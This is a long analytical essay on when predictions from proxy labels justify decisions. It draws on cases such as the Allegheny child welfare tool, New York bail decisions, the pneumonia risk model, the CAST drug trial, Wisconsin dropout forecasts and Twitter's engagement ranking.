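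A hospital records a stroke only if the patient comes in and a doctor suspects a stroke, tests for it and reads the result correctly. A model trained to predict strokes from such records therefore partly learns who seeks care, a problem that Mullainathan and Obermeyer raise in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They stress that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly. Many features in medical records could contribute to the problem. A past screening test, for example, might raise a patient's predicted risk of stroke only because it identifies someone who goes to the doctor. The prediction would hold up on new records, since people who went to the doctor before will probably go again. If a hospital used the score to decide whom to test, it would direct tests towards people who already get them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that such models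 can magnify existing errors.

*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found that emergency doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Later evidence can reveal a stroke that doctors missed at first, which made it possible to measure this difference. A model trained on the original diagnoses would have counted the patients with missed strokes as not having had one.

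### Outcomes that earlier decisions have changed

Even a perfect record of events can be the wrong label, because the events may depend on what officials or doctors did. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of what they call target variable bias. One is outcome measurement error, the gap between what someone wants to measure and what is recorded, as when a company uses managers' reviews to measure job performance and the managers favour people like themselves. The other four arise when a decision affects the outcome.

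Intervention effects occur when past help or harm changed the outcome. If a school tutored its weakest pupils and they passed, a model trained on the results may predict that similar pupils will pass without tutoring. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models underestimate risk most for high-risk people who would respond best to help.

Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only after one of the possible decisions. Re-arrest, for example, can be observed only for defendants whom a judge releases. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the Allegheny model, started with 82,211 records of children named in calls, but trained the removal model only on the 45,801 records from cases the county had investigated. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the other 36,410.

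Selection bias arises because past decision-makers did not choose at random. A bank that seldom lent to self-employed people has few records of their repayment, and those few come from applicants who looked unusually safe. A model trained on these records may predict repayment poorly when the bank starts lending to self-employed people more freely.

Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. A hotline worker might hear fear in a caller's voice and send an investigator, and the danger behind that fear might later lead to a child's removal. The data include the investigation and the removal but not the fear. Standard methods for estimating the effects of decisions cannot fully correct for an unrecorded cause.

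Which of these problems matter depends on how the model is used. If a model estimates forest cover from satellite images, the estimate does not change the forest, so only measurement error is a concern. The same is true when a model predicts whether people would call a comment toxic. In these tasks, information that only a human has is an advantage, because the human can use it to correct the model. All five problems can arise in bail, lending, tutoring and medical treatment.

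Different decisions call for different forecasts. An agency that offers help needs to know what would happen without the help, while a bank needs to know whether an applicant would default if it made the loan. Research on how people work with predictive tools has mostly ignored these distinctions. In 66 of the 72 experiments that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, the researchers treated the proxy as the true target, gave people and models the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

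In 1995 Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86. But a more readable model trained on the same data associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors said this was probably because they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved lives.

Suppose pneumonia kills 20 per cent of asthmatic patients and 10 per cent of others on an ordinary ward, but only 5 per cent of asthmatic patients in intensive care. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care and everyone else goes to the ward, the recorded death rates are 5 and 10 per cent. A perfect forecast of recorded deaths would therefore give asthmatic patients half the risk of the others, although on the ward they would have twice the risk. If a hospital used this forecast to send low-risk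 patients home, asthmatic patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, observes that the deaths were counted correctly. The data recorded deaths under the care that patients actually received, but clinicians wanted a counterfactual quantity, the risk of death if all patients received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and reserves "label bias" for a narrower fault, a difference between the labels in the data and the facts they are supposed to record. Better records correct label bias but not target specification bias. Data on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal this mismatch either, because the doctors would still treat asthmatic patients differently.

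Tal rejects the objection that machine learning only promises to reproduce patterns in the world and that a model which does so is accurate, because it confuses the labels with the quantity they stand for. Tal compares the case with timekeeping. The official second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide, so physicists don't judge a clock only by whether it matches another. They also vary conditions such as the density of the atoms, estimate how the clock would behave in the ideal case, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers of medical tools to report accuracy in the same way, against the quantity that clinicians need.

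The comparison is useful, but medicine has no agreed equivalent of the undisturbed atom. Somebody has to decide what to hold equal, and Tal accepts that this takes clinical judgement and that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree. Actual deaths are also the right target for some purposes. A hospital manager who wants to know how many deaths to expect next winter under current practice does not need to know how many there would be if asthmatic patients went to the ordinary ward.

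### Removal from home and injuries in hospital

The Allegheny tool is open to most of these objections, since it predicts a court's decision and was trained on cases that staff had chosen to investigate. One question in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) is whether the tool just predicts decisions by the child welfare system. The tool's developers have better evidence than most that it does more than that.

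*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, covers 47,305 children scored for their risk of foster care. It compares the 5 per cent with the highest scores with the half who had the lowest. Of the high-scoring children, 14.5 per cent had a hospital visit for an injury, against 4.9 per cent of the low-scoring children. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per cent for injuries that doctors linked to abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 per cent for self-harm. The scores were not associated with cancer. The researchers concluded that the risk of foster care is "a reasonable proxy for child harm".

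A tenfold difference in abuse injuries is hard to explain if the score reflects only the habits of courts and caseworkers. Hospitals collected the injury data for their own purposes, and a judge's later decision does not change whether an arm was broken. This evidence supports the target premise, and the developers of the hospital cost score had nothing comparable.

Coston and colleagues warn, however, that a measure used for checking may share the flaws of the measure it checks. A doctor who knows that a family has a record with the agency may be quicker to label an injury as abuse. Poverty might also raise both the rate of accidents and the chance of removal. The figures for injuries of any cause don't depend on the doctor's suspicion, but poverty could still affect them.

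The hospital evidence is also weaker for Black children. In the developers' methodology report, the odds of a later injury visit were 1.89 times as high after a high-risk referral among non-Black children and 1.41 times as high among Black children. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were 2.23 and 1.30. These ratios compare high scores with lower scores within each group, so they don't test for label bias between the groups. A score could track harm well within each group and still differ between equally endangered children from different groups. Testing for this bias would require comparing injury rates among Black and non-Black children with the same score, as Obermeyer's team compared illness among patients with the same cost score.

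The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited the tool. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* notes that the county doesn't use the tool to screen allegations of abuse or severe neglect, because it must investigate those anyway. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) likewise describes the tool as an aid for general protective service referrals, which staff may investigate or dismiss. The hospital study, however, included children referred for abuse as well as neglect. Its most striking result, on abuse injuries, may therefore come largely from cases in which nobody would consult the score. Evidence from only the referrals that staff may dismiss would be more relevant.

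The ACLU's broader complaint is that design choices work as policy. Its *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes the worry that a tool will reproduce past discrimination and that people will accept the results as science. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, the audit found higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. These differences do not prove label bias, because the families' needs may differ too. But the model's inputs include jail, probation and behavioural health records, which partly measure a family's contact with public agencies. Such contact could easily predict removal better than it predicts harm. That alone would not meet Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition for leaving a feature out, but the condition would hold if, among otherwise similar families, those with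 more contact had more removals and less harm.

### When nobody can observe the true outcome

Developers can still find out how much a conclusion depends on the label. A sensitivity analysis asks how large the bias would have to be to overturn it. In the two districts, let d be the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. The ratio of true reoffending rates is

North / South = (0.10 / d of North) / (0.05 / d of South) = 2 × (d of South / d of North).

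North is the more dangerous district only if an offence there is less than twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one in South. A court may not know the exact chance of arrest in either district, but it may know enough about patrols and unsolved crimes to judge whether a factor of two is plausible. If a factor of two is plausible, the court should not rely on the difference between the scores. The simulation with different values of ρ worked the same way. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers may simulate only the kind of bias that suits their method and become too confident in the result.

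When the true outcome is expensive but possible to observe, developers can collect it for a small random sample. If interviewers could learn in confidence whether 400 people in each district had reoffended, an estimate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is too little data to train a good model, but enough to tell whether two districts have equal rates or rates of 20 and 10 per cent. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using such samples to check which features improve predictions of the true outcome. The sample has to include people whom the usual records miss, and the answers have to be more trustworthy than those records, which is far from certain when people are asked about crime.

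It also helps to use several targets, as the Allegheny team did with removals and injuries, provided the records don't share the same fault. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased record to expose a biased one, and they leave open how to proceed without it. If people with equal scores differ by group on the unbiased record, they also differ on the true outcome, but noise in that record can hide a real difference.

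Statistical methods that infer a hidden outcome from several records usually assume that errors in the different records are independent. Arrest and conviction records don't fit this assumption, because an offence that never leads to an arrest will hardly ever lead to a conviction. A survey of crime victims also has errors, but it can count offences that the police never heard about.

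## Prediction and decision: when a good forecast supports acting on it

An unbiased record and an accurate model don't settle the use premise, which concerns what happens when people act on the forecast. Some decisions require little more than a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Prediction Policy Problems*, using two decisions about rain. A policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another policymaker, who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, needs only the chance of rain, because an umbrella keeps its owner dry without affecting the weather.

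Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome, and π the payoff, which depends on both. Changing the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (at the actual Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀.

The first term is the direct effect of the decision. Its size depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the effect the decision has by changing Y, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so the second term is zero. The first term is zero for a rain dance, because its only intended benefit is to cause rain. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like whether to carry an umbrella "prediction policy problems".

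Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who will die within the year. They trained a model on 65,395 operations, using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. About 4 per cent of all patients died in the period, but among the tenth the model ranked riskiest, 24 per cent died. Giving those patients' operations to eligible patients at average risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations across Medicare and redirect $158 million.

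It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Wang and colleagues doubt that patients would accept this, and note that patients differ in how much they gain from surgery and how much risk they will take. They concede the objection is weaker if the model screens out only the riskiest 1 per cent, of whom more than 40 per cent died. The forecast is useful in either case, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

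### Bail in New York

The best-known evidence for acting on forecasts comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a New York City judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The model used the current charge, the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race. Its main target was failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Courts record missed dates wherever the defendant lives, so this target largely avoids the label bias in arrest data.

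The bail decision is also like the decision to carry an umbrella. Judges don't need an experiment to learn how jail affects the outcome, because a person in jail cannot skip court. They do need to predict what the defendant would do if released, and they seemed to do this poorly. They released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

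But the records show outcomes only for released defendants, which is known as the selective labels problem. A judge may see things the file omits, such as family in the courtroom, and release the defendants who have such support. Jailed defendants would then be riskier than released defendants with identical files, and a model trained on released defendants would underestimate the risk of those in jail.

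The researchers avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. New York courts assign judges to shifts in a way that gives both kinds similar defendants on average. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The outcomes of the lenient judges' 90 are all on record, so the researchers can let the model choose ten of those 90 to jail. Both groups then have 80 people released, and the researchers can compare missed court dates without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. In the real data, the model matched the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing about half as many extra people.

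This method can test only a policy of jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate a new policy for the whole city, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar files to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. In the simulation, the new policy reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear. These larger figures rest on a stronger assumption than the comparison between judges does.

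The other difficulty is that judges may care about more than the target, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. If a judge jails a man who would certainly come to court, because the judge fears for the man's wife, a comparison based only on court appearance counts the decision as a mistake. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes. At the judges' own release rate, the model's choices also reduced re-arrests, including those for violent crimes. The gains remained nearly as large when the researchers barred the model from increasing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. These checks cannot cover considerations missing from the records, such as whether a defendant would lose a job.

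Some of the judges' departures from the model look like errors. The researchers trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, and its decisions led to better outcomes than the judges' own. This suggests that judges reacted to details of individual cases that were poor predictors of risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

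### When treatment made the forecast true

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk was a poor guide to whom to send home, because data on patients in hospital couldn't show the effect of sending them home. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), the original researchers had openly assumed that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home, which was false for patients with asthma. Bail decisions seem to avoid this problem because jail has an obvious effect on missed court dates.

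According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors also suggested that people with asthma might pay close attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. That advantage might remain if the admission policy changed, but the benefit of intensive care would not. The death rates alone cannot separate the two effects. Although its neural networks were the most accurate models, the team chose not to use them on patients and used a simpler statistical model instead.

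*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns against using forecasts of risk "under current care" to decide how aggressively to treat each patient. They stay correct as long as doctors keep treating patients as before, but in that case the forecasts serve little purpose.

### Models that stay accurate while doing harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that monitoring accuracy after deployment is not a reliable safeguard, because it can reward a harmful model. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so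 the hospital withholds treatment from the patients more likely to benefit.

Suppose the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, and that 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast ones survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow tumours, but only 20 of the patients with fast ones would survive without it. Ranking patients by tumour growth gives an AUC of 0.60. After the hospital stops treating fast tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the patients who were predicted to do worse now do even worse.

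van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes than before. They prove that a model can be both. When doctors treat only patients with good prospects, the model is self-fulfilling whenever the treatment never makes survival less likely, which is true of many useful treatments. Its accuracy on past data does not enter into the conditions at all.

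A useful model can also become less accurate once people act on its predictions. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to people a model flags as being at high risk of a heart attack and the drugs work, those people have fewer heart attacks and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

A calibration check would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent of them now survive. But successful treatment also makes forecasts wrong. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated only if doctors treat everyone as before or change treatment only for patients whose outcomes the change doesn't affect. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and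 after deployment is useless for deciding treatment.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they do not show how often real models do such harm. To find out whether a particular model helps, the paper recommends giving it to some randomly chosen groups of clinicians and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

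Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had already given a general account of forecasts that affect outcomes in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people use the model. With ℓ as the loss, or penalty for error, the model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

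PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, where Z is drawn from D(θ_S).

Suppose a bank forecasts the same chance of default, p, for all borrowers and charges more interest when p is higher. The extra payments push some borrowers into default, so the true default rate is 0.06 + 0.4p. If the bank first forecasts 6 per cent, 8.4 per cent of borrowers default. It retrains on that figure, sees 9.4 per cent default, and eventually settles at 10 per cent. This forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, yet it causes four of the ten percentage points of default. The forecast that minimizes average squared error is zero. The bank would then charge the lowest rate, 6 per cent of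 borrowers would default, and the average squared error would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

Here the optimum happens to suit the borrowers, but the definition depends only on the loss. If the default rate were 0.1 + 0.9p, a forecast of certain default would be both stable and optimal, with no error, and every borrower would default.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ measures how strongly the loss curves, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. In both versions of the bank example, γ/β is 1, so retraining converges, to 10 per cent in one and universal default in the other.

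### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has long used proxies to make decisions. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A surrogate must predict that outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate must also benefit patients.

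The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of a good forecast that did not support acting on it. Doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many American doctors prescribed them for that reason. Investigators confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

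The forecast was accurate, since extra heartbeats did predict death. The drugs reduced these beats, which were the proxy, but the death rate more than doubled. Fleming and DeMets later wrote that correlating with an outcome does not make a measure a valid surrogate for it.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a test in 1989. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if a trial that tests for an effect on the surrogate also validly tests for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, Prentice asked whether the surrogate predicts the outcome and captures the treatment's whole effect on it. If T is the treatment, the second requirement is

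P(Y* | Y, T) = P(Y* | Y).

Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. Mhasawade's team set the same condition for proxies that come before the outcome, with group in place of treatment. The heart drugs failed this condition because they had a deadly effect that a count of extra heartbeats did not capture.

Checking the criterion requires a trial that records the true outcome, which researchers hoped to avoid, and a surrogate that passes for one drug may fail for another with different side effects. The comparison can also mislead, because patients with few extra beats on placebo may have healthier hearts than patients who needed a drug to reach the same number. Grouping patients by the surrogate therefore partly undoes the randomisation. Still, developers of risk scores seldom attempt such a strict test, although an agency that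 acts on a score often hopes, as a doctor does, that improving the recorded outcome will improve the real one.

### Predicting who will drop out of school

Wisconsin schools had good forecasts of which students would graduate on time, but little evidence about how to act on them. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of the system's data, covering more than 200,000 students. Nearly 97 per cent of the students the system rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those rated high risk.

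Comparing students just above and just below a cut-off between risk categories can show whether the ratings helped. These students are almost alike, but schools see different labels for them, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be an effect of the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 12), which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit and with none. The estimate applies to students near the cut-off and may not hold for those at greatest risk.

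One explanation is that schools didn't know how to respond. The state recommended that they start with high-risk students and published an action guide. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether the scores identified the wrong students or the help did not work.

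Randomised trials elsewhere have been similarly discouraging. In a trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. Absence is a standard warning sign of dropping out, but reducing it may not lead to more graduations, just as suppressing irregular heartbeats did not reduce deaths in CAST. A one-year trial was too short to test this.

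Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that, within a school, test scores and other individual features add little information about who will graduate. Ten per cent of the state's dropouts come from five schools. Individual features make the forecast slightly more accurate, but schools only need to find students who are not already very likely to graduate. The researchers show that if help works about equally well for all such students, choosing them by school and district would raise graduation at least as much as choosing them by individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this is also "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes", since a state can send money or training to a school.

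The use premise is in doubt here, and the comparison premise also fails because a cheaper alternative appears to do as well with less data about children. That result depends on Wisconsin's pattern of segregation, though, and the researchers caution against applying it to places such as New York City.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that such trouble is typical of predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition excludes a model that grades essays by imitating past graders, since it predicts no future event, and one that sends police to particular streets, since it does not decide about individuals. They collected 47 likely examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight for their wide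 use and serious consequences.

| System | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest or missed court date | Release before trial, or amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referral | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Varies, such as enrolment until next autumn | Whether to offer a student help |
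| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | An assessment of high suicide risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health-care costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what rate |

"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to using predictions about people to make decisions about them. One is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student who is about to move to another city may be very likely to leave school, but tutoring will not change that. The target a model predicts may also not match the construct it stands for. The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data, as when courts across the country use a tool developed on a small sample of defendants in Ohio.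 Social outcomes are also hard for anyone to predict. COMPAS, which has 137 features available, predicts reoffending about as well as a formula with two.

The remaining objections concern how the systems treat people. Error rates differ between groups, and no calibrated but imperfect model can equalise all the error rates when the groups have different underlying rates of the outcome. People often have no practical way to contest a score. They may also change their behaviour to suit the measure. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by how many years of life each patient stood to gain. It could have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

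Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for every objection against every system. They argue that the flaws come from the method itself, so the next system will probably share them. Since developers win public acceptance by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, a system that fails to deliver these does not meet even the minimum conditions for legitimacy. They therefore presume that such systems are illegitimate, and a developer would have to rebut this presumption by answering 27 questions before deployment. The burden is lighter when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

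Much of this evidence is indirect, since "partial" can mean that the flaw appeared in a similar system or follows from the researchers' own analysis. Evidence that a flaw exists also does not show how much damage it does, or whether that damage outweighs the system's benefits. The presumption is a reasonable rule about who must supply evidence for decisions as serious as jail or foster care, but it is much less well supported as a verdict on systems that nobody has yet examined.

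### Compared with human decision-makers

One reply is that people have these flaws too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and find that each offers a "free lunch", with large benefits at no net cost to the government. They take this as a reason to develop more algorithms and evaluate them carefully, not necessarily to expand the use of the ones they studied. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

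This reply works best against the objection about limits to prediction. If a crime is hard to foresee, a judge cannot foresee it either, and the bail study suggests that judges do worse than a model. Unrepresentative data affect judges too, since they see outcomes only for the defendants they release. But a judge can notice that a case is unusual, which a fixed model may miss.

Whether a predictive tool treats people more unequally than human decision-makers do has to be judged case by case. The simulated bail policy could reduce racial disparities, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which the Allegheny tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the decisions made before it was introduced. The mathematical limit on equalising error rates applies to any calibrated forecaster, human or not, so it is no reason to prefer human decision-makers.

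The objections about contesting decisions and gaming measures still partly hold. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal, although the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A secret model with thousands of inputs is harder to contest than a judge, but a short published formula might be easier to contest than either. Defendants can also game a judge by rehearsing what to say, but a single score used everywhere is a more predictable target. The pressure on the score is even greater when developers train another system to optimize it.

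Showing that a model predicts better than people do does little to resolve target mismatch or the gap between prediction and intervention. The comparison assumes that the recorded outcome is the right target and that the available action will help. New York bail comes closest to meeting those conditions, because the law specified the relevant risk, missing a court date, and jail prevents it. Even there, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend, an effect that a forecast of missed court dates leaves out. In Wisconsin, a counsellor who predicted dropouts as well as the model did would still have needed an effective way to help those students.

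There are alternatives to a model besides the judgment of judges and doctors. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities set priorities using broad categories such as age and occupation. People could understand and debate these rules, which also gave health workers priority partly in return for the risks they had taken. For college places or research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. For bail, they cite research showing that court-date reminders reduce failures to appear. The bail study could not have shown this benefit, because it compared judges and a model only on whom to jail and whom to release.

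## Preference predictors: whether choices and ratings show what people want

A preference predictor is meant to serve the person whose behaviour it predicts, whereas a judge uses a risk score on the public's behalf. The predictor's makers infer that what people choose or rate highly serves them. This inference rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. If the inference holds, a video site that accurately predicts what viewers will watch can serve them by offering those videos.

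But "serving" someone could mean at least four things. Suppose a student opens a video app at eleven at night and clicks on one clip after another of strangers arguing. When the app asks what it should show more of, the student answers "documentaries". Looking back over the month with a clear head, the student would rather have spent those evenings on the Italian lessons the app also offers. And because the student has slept badly for weeks, and wrongly believes that five hours is enough, it would be best for the student to close the app and go to bed.

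The developer can record clicks for every user, and stated wants for users who answer surveys. Finding out what people endorse on reflection takes more work. Welfare is harder still to measure, because the student is mistaken about it and so can't report it accurately. A model trained on clicks would recommend quarrels, while one trained on survey answers would recommend documentaries, and both could predict their own targets very accurately.

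Choices are evidence of preferences only if we assume something about how people choose. Many AI systems assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip:

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c)),

where U(c) is the expected value of option c to the chooser and β measures how reliably the person picks well. If tea is worth one unit more than coffee and β is 1, the person picks tea 73 per cent of the time. But as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out from earlier work, the same behaviour fits someone who acts to frustrate their own preferences. In the formula, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. Nobody believes that tea drinkers secretly prefer coffee, but the choices alone can't rule it out. The assumption that people choose well is much less safe for a tired student at midnight.

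### An impulsive and a reflective self

A party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, but a host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, thinking ahead about the whole visit. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

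Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q, and the impulsive self takes over with probability p. On average the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then prolongs the visit by an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. So

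items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected welfare is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens when W is 1 and v is 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | about 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |

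Both changes lengthen the average visit from 10 items to 14, so a platform that records only visit length cannot tell them apart. If the platform kept raising p, visits would reach 15 items at p = 5/6, where the user's welfare falls to zero, and beyond that the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. This may help explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

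The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare. It does harm because it assumes that users want whatever they keep watching, so better motives would not help. But content that is hard to stop watching is not always bad. If items also improve as p rises, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5 and then begins to fall. In that case, engagement is a good target only up to that point.

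The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user, so it can explain why the student's clicks differ from their considered wish to learn Italian, but it can't explain why the student would be better off asleep.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this kind of ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all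 the tweets in random order.

The second set of tweets controls for which accounts people follow, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The tweets the algorithm selected still expressed more anger than the second set, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. The political tweets it selected were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

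For each tweet, the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, participants rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. The ratings count against defending the algorithm on the grounds that people enjoy angry political tweets but have no way to follow only the angry ones.

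An obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person wanted most out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but they were less partisan almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform that switched from clicks to surveys might make its users happier but show them less from people who disagree with them.

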